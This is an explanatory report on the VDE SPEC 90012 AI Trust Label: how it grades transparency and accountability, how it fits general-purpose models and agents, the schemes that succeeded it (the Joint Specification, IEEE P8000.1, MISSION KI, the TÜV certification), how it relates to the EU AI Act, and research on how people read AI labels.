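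*Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, gives reasons not to assume that a company with an A for transparency also meets the transparency duties in the AI Act. The paper compares seven documents, including VDE SPEC 90012, the AI Act, the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group and an ISO standard on AI terms. For each of 24 criteria, it records whether a document clearly adopts the criterion, does not adopt it or leaves this unclear. At least two of the researchers assessed each document, and a larger group settled disagreements.

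No two of the seven treat transparency in fully compatible ways. Genovesi and colleagues list VDE SPEC 90012 among the three whose definition is unclear or missing. Its list of terms includes explainability, but reliability is the only one of the five values with an entry. The VCIO model defines values through criteria and indicators instead, so a reader has to work through 12 questions to find out what "transparency" covers.

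Of the documents compared, only VDE SPEC 90012 and the AI Act clearly treat regulators and public authorities as a group with its own need for information. Many of the answers in VDE SPEC 90012 depend on what the "competent authorities" can see. However, it is the only document that does not clearly make a system's intended purpose part of transparency. Indicator R1.1 does require developers to describe and publish the intended uses, but the result counts toward the grade for reliability. Two products could therefore have the same transparency grade even if only one vendor explains what its product is for.

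Genovesi and colleagues also count VDE SPEC 90012 among the documents under which users should be told they are dealing with AI. None of its 53 indicators is directly about this, so its inclusion depends on their decision to count clearly implied intentions as well as explicit ones.

### General-purpose models and agents

The consortium took its definition of an AI system from the Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021. The draft covered software made with listed techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods, that pursues objectives set by humans. This definition is broad enough to include a large language model, but the questions fit such a model less well because they are written for a product with a known purpose.

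To earn an A on R1.1, developers need a complete description of the conditions in which the system should operate, and under the definitions each system has exactly one such set of conditions. This is feasible for a robot lawnmower, but a general-purpose model may draft contracts in one product and tutor children in another, so its developers can't describe all its operating conditions. They also can't list everyone it will affect, which the fairness questions require.

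The top grade for explainability is even harder to reach, because it requires a system whose entire reasoning people can follow for every possible outcome. Hallensleben told Strehlitz in 2022 that nobody knew whether a neural network's individual decisions could be explained even in principle. A large model would get a low grade here, which is informative but wouldn't help a buyer choose between two such models.

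A company that builds on someone else's model may not know where the training data came from or how many parameters the model has. The partial label would let the model's supplier answer such questions but does not require it to. Of the seven documents that Genovesi and colleagues compared, only the AI Act explicitly covers this situation, by requiring suppliers of general-purpose models to inform the companies that build on them. Most of the others date from 2019 to 2022, before such models were widely available.

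AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, expose a gap in the rules for skipping indicators. The five indicators on human oversight apply to three arrangements: a person makes the final decision, a person can intervene in each decision, or a person monitors the system in operation and can intervene in its design. An assessor may skip the indicators for any arrangement that the product doesn't use. If nobody supervises an agent, the assessor can skip all five. Hauschke and Hildebrandt probably assumed that every product would use one of the three arrangements, since they give no rule for a criterion whose indicators have all been skipped. If that criterion is left out of the grade, an unsupervised agent with good records and a good feedback channel gets an A for accountability.

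## Who has taken up the specification, and whether the label is in use

Several newer schemes have reused the method in VDE SPEC 90012, but as of December 2026 there is no public record of any product carrying the AI Trust Label. VDE and its partners had expected the label to spread quickly.

### A Franco-German label by 2023

In October 2022 VDE and its consortium announced a memorandum of cooperation with Confiance.ai, a French programme. Confiance.ai had 13 founding partners, including Airbus, Renault and Thales, and a wider circle of about 50. According to Euro Security, the two sides planned to create a joint label in 2023, connect it closely to future harmonised standards and then take it to the European level. Each side would contribute its existing work to a shared list of the features that make AI trustworthy and ways to measure them.

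Hallensleben was convinced that "only those products that carry the label will ultimately prevail" worldwide, according to Schlichtmeier (2022) in *Trustworthy AI Label*.

The partners missed their date, and in November 2024 IEEE Standards Association (2024), the standards arm of a worldwide engineering organisation, was still inviting companies and policymakers to help develop the label. Companies have meanwhile sold AI products around the world without it, so Hallensleben's prediction has not come true. The prediction also hasn't been properly tested, because buyers have had no labelled products to choose.

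### The Joint Specification and IEEE's draft standard

The Franco-German partnership produced Joint Specification V1.0, which the IEEE Standards Association announced on 21 November 2024. IEEE created it with VDE, the French association Positive AI and IRT SystemX, the research institute that coordinated Confiance.ai. The specification combines VDE SPEC 90012 with Positive AI's framework and IEEE CertifAIEd, an AI ethics certification programme that already had 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries.

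The Joint Specification gives a system six grades, for human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data management, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, and effects on society and the environment. Unlike VDE SPEC 90012, it separates ecology from fairness, much as the 2020 label did, and it gives human oversight its own grade but not accountability.

The partners then gave the text to IEEE, where a working group is turning it into a standard called P8000.1. Jean-Philippe Faure, who led the Joint Specification project, chairs the group. IEEE explains that the planned standard has seven scores because accountability is again a separate principle. The seven are now the same as the requirements in the 2019 ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group.

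An unsupervised AI agent can get an A for accountability under VDE SPEC 90012. Scoring oversight separately from accountability could help, because the assessor would have to enter something for oversight, even if only "not applicable", and a buyer could ask why.

The project has moved slowly since the transfer. According to IEEE, its board approved a modified authorisation in September 2025, and the working group approved its first draft on 22 April 2026. The board issued a new authorisation on 4 June 2026. The IEEE Standards Association's 2025 project description, *Standard for a Method to Assess the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence*, covers a method for giving grades. The 2026 version, *Standard for a Method and Criteria to Assess the Trustworthiness*, adds criteria for use from development through operation, and for both single components and complete systems. In summer 2026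 P8000.1 was still an active project with no approved standard, which would have to come before any rating service or certification programme.

The working group also wants assessors to select the criteria that fit regional norms, legal systems and cultural values. This departs from Hallensleben's plan for a description that is the same in every jurisdiction. If assessors in two regions select different criteria, the same fairness score may mean different things for two products. Buyers who compare products across borders would then need to know which criteria each score is based on.

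### The MISSION KI quality standard

The scheme closest to VDE SPEC 90012 comes from MISSION KI, a German federal initiative that ran from May 2023 to December 2025 under acatech, the German academy of science and engineering. acatech's *MISSION KI* puts the initiative's funding at €32.5 million, which also paid for work on data sharing and support for start-ups. acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023) announced an early plan for a consortium to develop quality standards and use them to define the initiative's own "voluntary AI quality label".

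On 26 November 2025 the partners presented a voluntary quality standard and a digital testing portal in Berlin. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) lists the developers as VDE, the consultancy PwC Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, TÜV AI.Lab and the AI Quality & Testing Hub, a company that VDE founded with the German state of Hesse. The announcement promises companies a test report and does not mention a label.

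The MISSION KI standard is for AI below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, and especially for start-ups and smaller firms. *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, names VDE SPEC 90012 as one of three main sources for the standard's test questions, along with a test catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS and the criteria that Germany's federal cybersecurity office wrote for AI cloud services. The standard also uses the VCIO model's four levels. Its six values are reliability, AI-specific cybersecurity, data quality and protection, non-discrimination, transparency, and human oversight.

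A company starts by describing what the system is for, what it consists of and where it will operate. In an analysis of protection needs, it then rates how critical each requirement is for that use, typically as high, moderate or low. The OECD entry gives the example of software that distributes electricity on technical grounds, where non-discrimination hardly matters but transparency matters a great deal, because operators and authorities must be able to check why power went where it did. Reliability always counts, but the company can leave out other values, wholly or in part, under conditions defined in the analysis.

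This analysis brings back the context that VDE's consortium left out in 2022. The AI Ethics Impact Group left it to regulators to rate uses. Under MISSION KI, the company rates its own use, so a company that underestimates the possible damage gets an easier test. An outside validator could catch this, but outside validation is optional.

The company then grades its system from A, the strongest fulfilment, to D, which means it does not meet the requirement. Where the need for protection is high, the system must reach an A. The OECD entry contains a newer description of the standard, in which every criterion must reach its target, and an older one, in which every value must.

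The difference could decide whether a product passes. Suppose the developers of a recruitment tool never check for unjustified bias but make it accessible and consult the people it affects. All three points fall under the value of non-discrimination. The tool fails if every criterion must reach its target, because bias matters in recruitment. If only the value must reach its target, good grades for accessibility and consultation might make up for the missing bias check. The newer rule is therefore closer to the minimum requirements of 2020 than to the averaging of 2022, at least above the level of single indicators.

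The standard also relies more on testing. Companies should support their grades with documents and technical tests. The portal guides them through the steps, stores the documentation and provides access to testing tools. Its code is open source. The result covers only the version the company assessed. It lapses if the intended purpose changes, outside conditions shift materially, or the developers modify the system significantly. Keeping the result valid could take more work than getting it if a product changes every few weeks.

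A pass means the company's measures look appropriate for the needs it identified, and the standard does not quantify the remaining risk. VDE expects public authorities to use the uniform criteria to compare AI products when buying them. They would have to read the reports to do so, because one product may have passed against lower targets than a competing product.

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists five healthcare applications as tests of MISSION KI's methods: detecting skin cancer in images, spotting risks before intubation, supporting decisions on tumour treatment, forecasting demand for ambulances, and training psychotherapists. The list gives no grades or error rates, so it doesn't show whether the methods found anything. Some of the choices are odd for a low-risk standard, since software that detects skin cancer may well count as high-risk under the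 AI Act.

The four schemes differ most in what they do with accountability, oversight and the environment.

| Scheme | Accountability | Human oversight | Environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDE SPEC 90012 (2022) | Own grade | Part of accountability | Part of fairness | Five grades, A to G |
| Joint Specification V1.0 (2024) | No grade of its own | Own grade | Graded with social well-being | Six grades |
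| MISSION KI (2025) | No grade of its own | Own grade | No grade of its own | Grades from A to D, then pass or fail |
| IEEE P8000.1 (draft, 2026) | Own score | Own score | Scored with societal well-being | Seven scores |

### Seals on offer, but no AI Trust Label

VDE still offers the specification for free and promotes it as a way to understand what makes a system trustworthy, but it refers companies that want a seal to the AI Quality & Testing Hub (AIQ), which evaluates and audits AI systems. According to VDE, Hallensleben said at the hub's opening that proving the quality of AI was harder than proving the quality of a car because there were no recognised evaluation criteria yet, no testing tools and "no standards to certify against".

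VDE's *Joachim Bürkle Is the New Managing Director* (2026) reports that AIQ has since launched its own product, an AI Quality Testing Framework, which can test AI models of all kinds for trustworthiness and security. Bürkle became managing director on 1 July 2026 and is responsible for establishing the framework on the market. The announcement mentions neither VDE SPEC 90012 nor the AI Trust Label.

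VDE also sells help with MISSION KI assessments. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a service that starts with a workshop on the customer's use case and ends with a report the customer can show to its own clients. VDE now has two services for companies that want to prove the quality of their AI, and neither gives them an AI Trust Label.

Companies may still be using the specification privately. Anyone can download it, and a company could work through the 53 questions to improve a product or answer a customer without telling the public. But a label works only if buyers see it, so private use wouldn't amount to the market that Hallensleben predicted.

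Products do carry certificates from related schemes. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification* covers Digicust's product Dexter IDP in its June 2024 version. CertifAIEd is one of the three sources of the Joint Specification, so this certificate is at most related to the AI Trust Label. It states that the product met all applicable requirements but doesn't grade it from A to G.

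Some of VDE's former partners have their own marks. TÜV SÜD, which helped write VDE SPEC 90012, offers a voluntary test mark for low-risk AI. PresseBox gives the example of mobile robots that coordinate their routes inside a factory. The tests vary with the application and cover energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety.

On 26 November 2026 the TÜV organisations presented a joint certification programme that will begin regular operation in 2027. TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* names three pilot partners: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, whose name suggests nursing care. In *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, the journalist René Hesse (2026) describes three certificates that companies can choose independently. One covers basic quality and safety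 for systems outside the high-risk area. Another covers the risks of a specific use, which are assessed through documents and site visits. The third adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system handles unexpected input.

TÜV AI.Lab, which developed this programme, also worked on MISSION KI. Both schemes start from what the system is for, as does TÜV SÜD's test mark, and IEEE's working group also wants assessments to consider context. MISSION KI kept the VCIO model's levels but dropped the AI Trust Label's main distinguishing feature, a grade that stays the same whatever the use. This is understandable, because a hospital or a police force wants to know whether a system is good enough for its own purpose. It can tell that from a fixed grade only if a regulator has said which grade the purpose requires, and no regulator appears to have done so with VDE's letter grades.

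### The label beside the AI Act

The AI Act makes the label only partly redundant. The Act was still taking effect in stages in July 2026, as Hesse's digital minister, Kristina Sinemus, noted in VDE's announcement about AIQ. VDE wrote in November 2025 that the Act contained only transparency requirements for limited-risk systems. A vendor of such a system could use a voluntary label to show buyers how it handles fairness or reliability, areas where the Act requires little or nothing.

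A high-risk system has to meet the Act's requirements whatever its label shows. Good grades could show that a vendor does more than the minimum, or help it organise its evidence, but they can't replace that evidence. Genovesi and colleagues found a mismatch in how transparency is defined, so a vendor would still have to check each legal duty separately.

The grades also don't give a vendor the presumption of conformity, because VDE SPEC 90012 is not a harmonised standard. Schlichtmeier wrote in 2022 that the German work was contributing to European standardisation for the AI Act. It may have influenced the people who write those standards, but a company can't use that influence as evidence of compliance when a market inspector asks for it.

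IEEE is not one of the three recognised European standards bodies, so even a finished P8000.1 would not by itself give a presumption of conformity. One of the three would have to adopt it as a European standard in response to a Commission request, and the Commission would then have to list it in the Official Journal.

The European committees have meanwhile been writing their own standards. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), which the German standards institute DIN published on 20 February, is a draft standard on quality management for "EU AI Act regulatory purposes". It covers how a company organises its work, which overlaps with many of the specification's questions about records and processes. As a draft, it gave no presumption of conformity either. If a final version does, companies that sell high-risk AI will have a strong reason to work on meeting it first and treat a voluntary label as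 an extra.

### Whether a label would change buyers' minds

A survey for the TÜV organisations suggests that the public likes AI seals. The polling institute forsa asked 1,009 people aged 16 and over, and 73% thought voluntary certifications and quality seals from independent bodies were important. When asked whom they would trust most with safety tests, 55% chose independent testing organisations and only 6% chose manufacturers. The TÜV organisations sell independent tests, so they have an interest in this result, and people who approve of seals in a survey may still ignore them when shopping. Hallensleben's slides show two routes to the label, and the low trust in manufacturers is a problem for the one in which a company declares its own grades.

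To study how people read AI labels, researchers at TU Dortmund interviewed 16 people, including developers, users and interested laypeople, and showed them prototypes of a different label. Like the VDE label, it resembles the EU energy label, but it grades a model's energy efficiency, robustness and accuracy from measurements. The participants first described one label, then compared it with a second and with other ways of presenting the same information, and finally discussed who should issue such labels. *Bridging the Communication Gap* and the Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* appear to describe the same interviews.

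Participants found the label clear, quick to read and simpler than any other format, but many would use it only alongside more detailed reports. Participants also misread some of it, especially the term "robustness", the weighting of the measurements and the overall score. VDE's label has no overall score to misread, and it uses letters, which participants suggested as an aid for colour-blind readers. But readers might misread "reliability" too, particularly since an A for reliability depends mostly on a developer's records.

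Half of the participants also doubted that an issuing body would be objective and feared bribery or manipulation, as had happened with other seals. None could name an obvious authority to issue a label. Given the forsa result, the public might trust a well-known testing organisation more than these answers suggest, but the two studies asked different people different questions.

Neither study was an experiment on trust or choice. To learn whether the AI Trust Label changes what people buy, researchers would have to offer similar groups the same products with and without it and compare their decisions. The Dortmund researchers warn that their participants may not be representative, and that they may have influenced the participants because they designed the labels themselves. They recommend a larger quantitative study of several designs in realistic situations.
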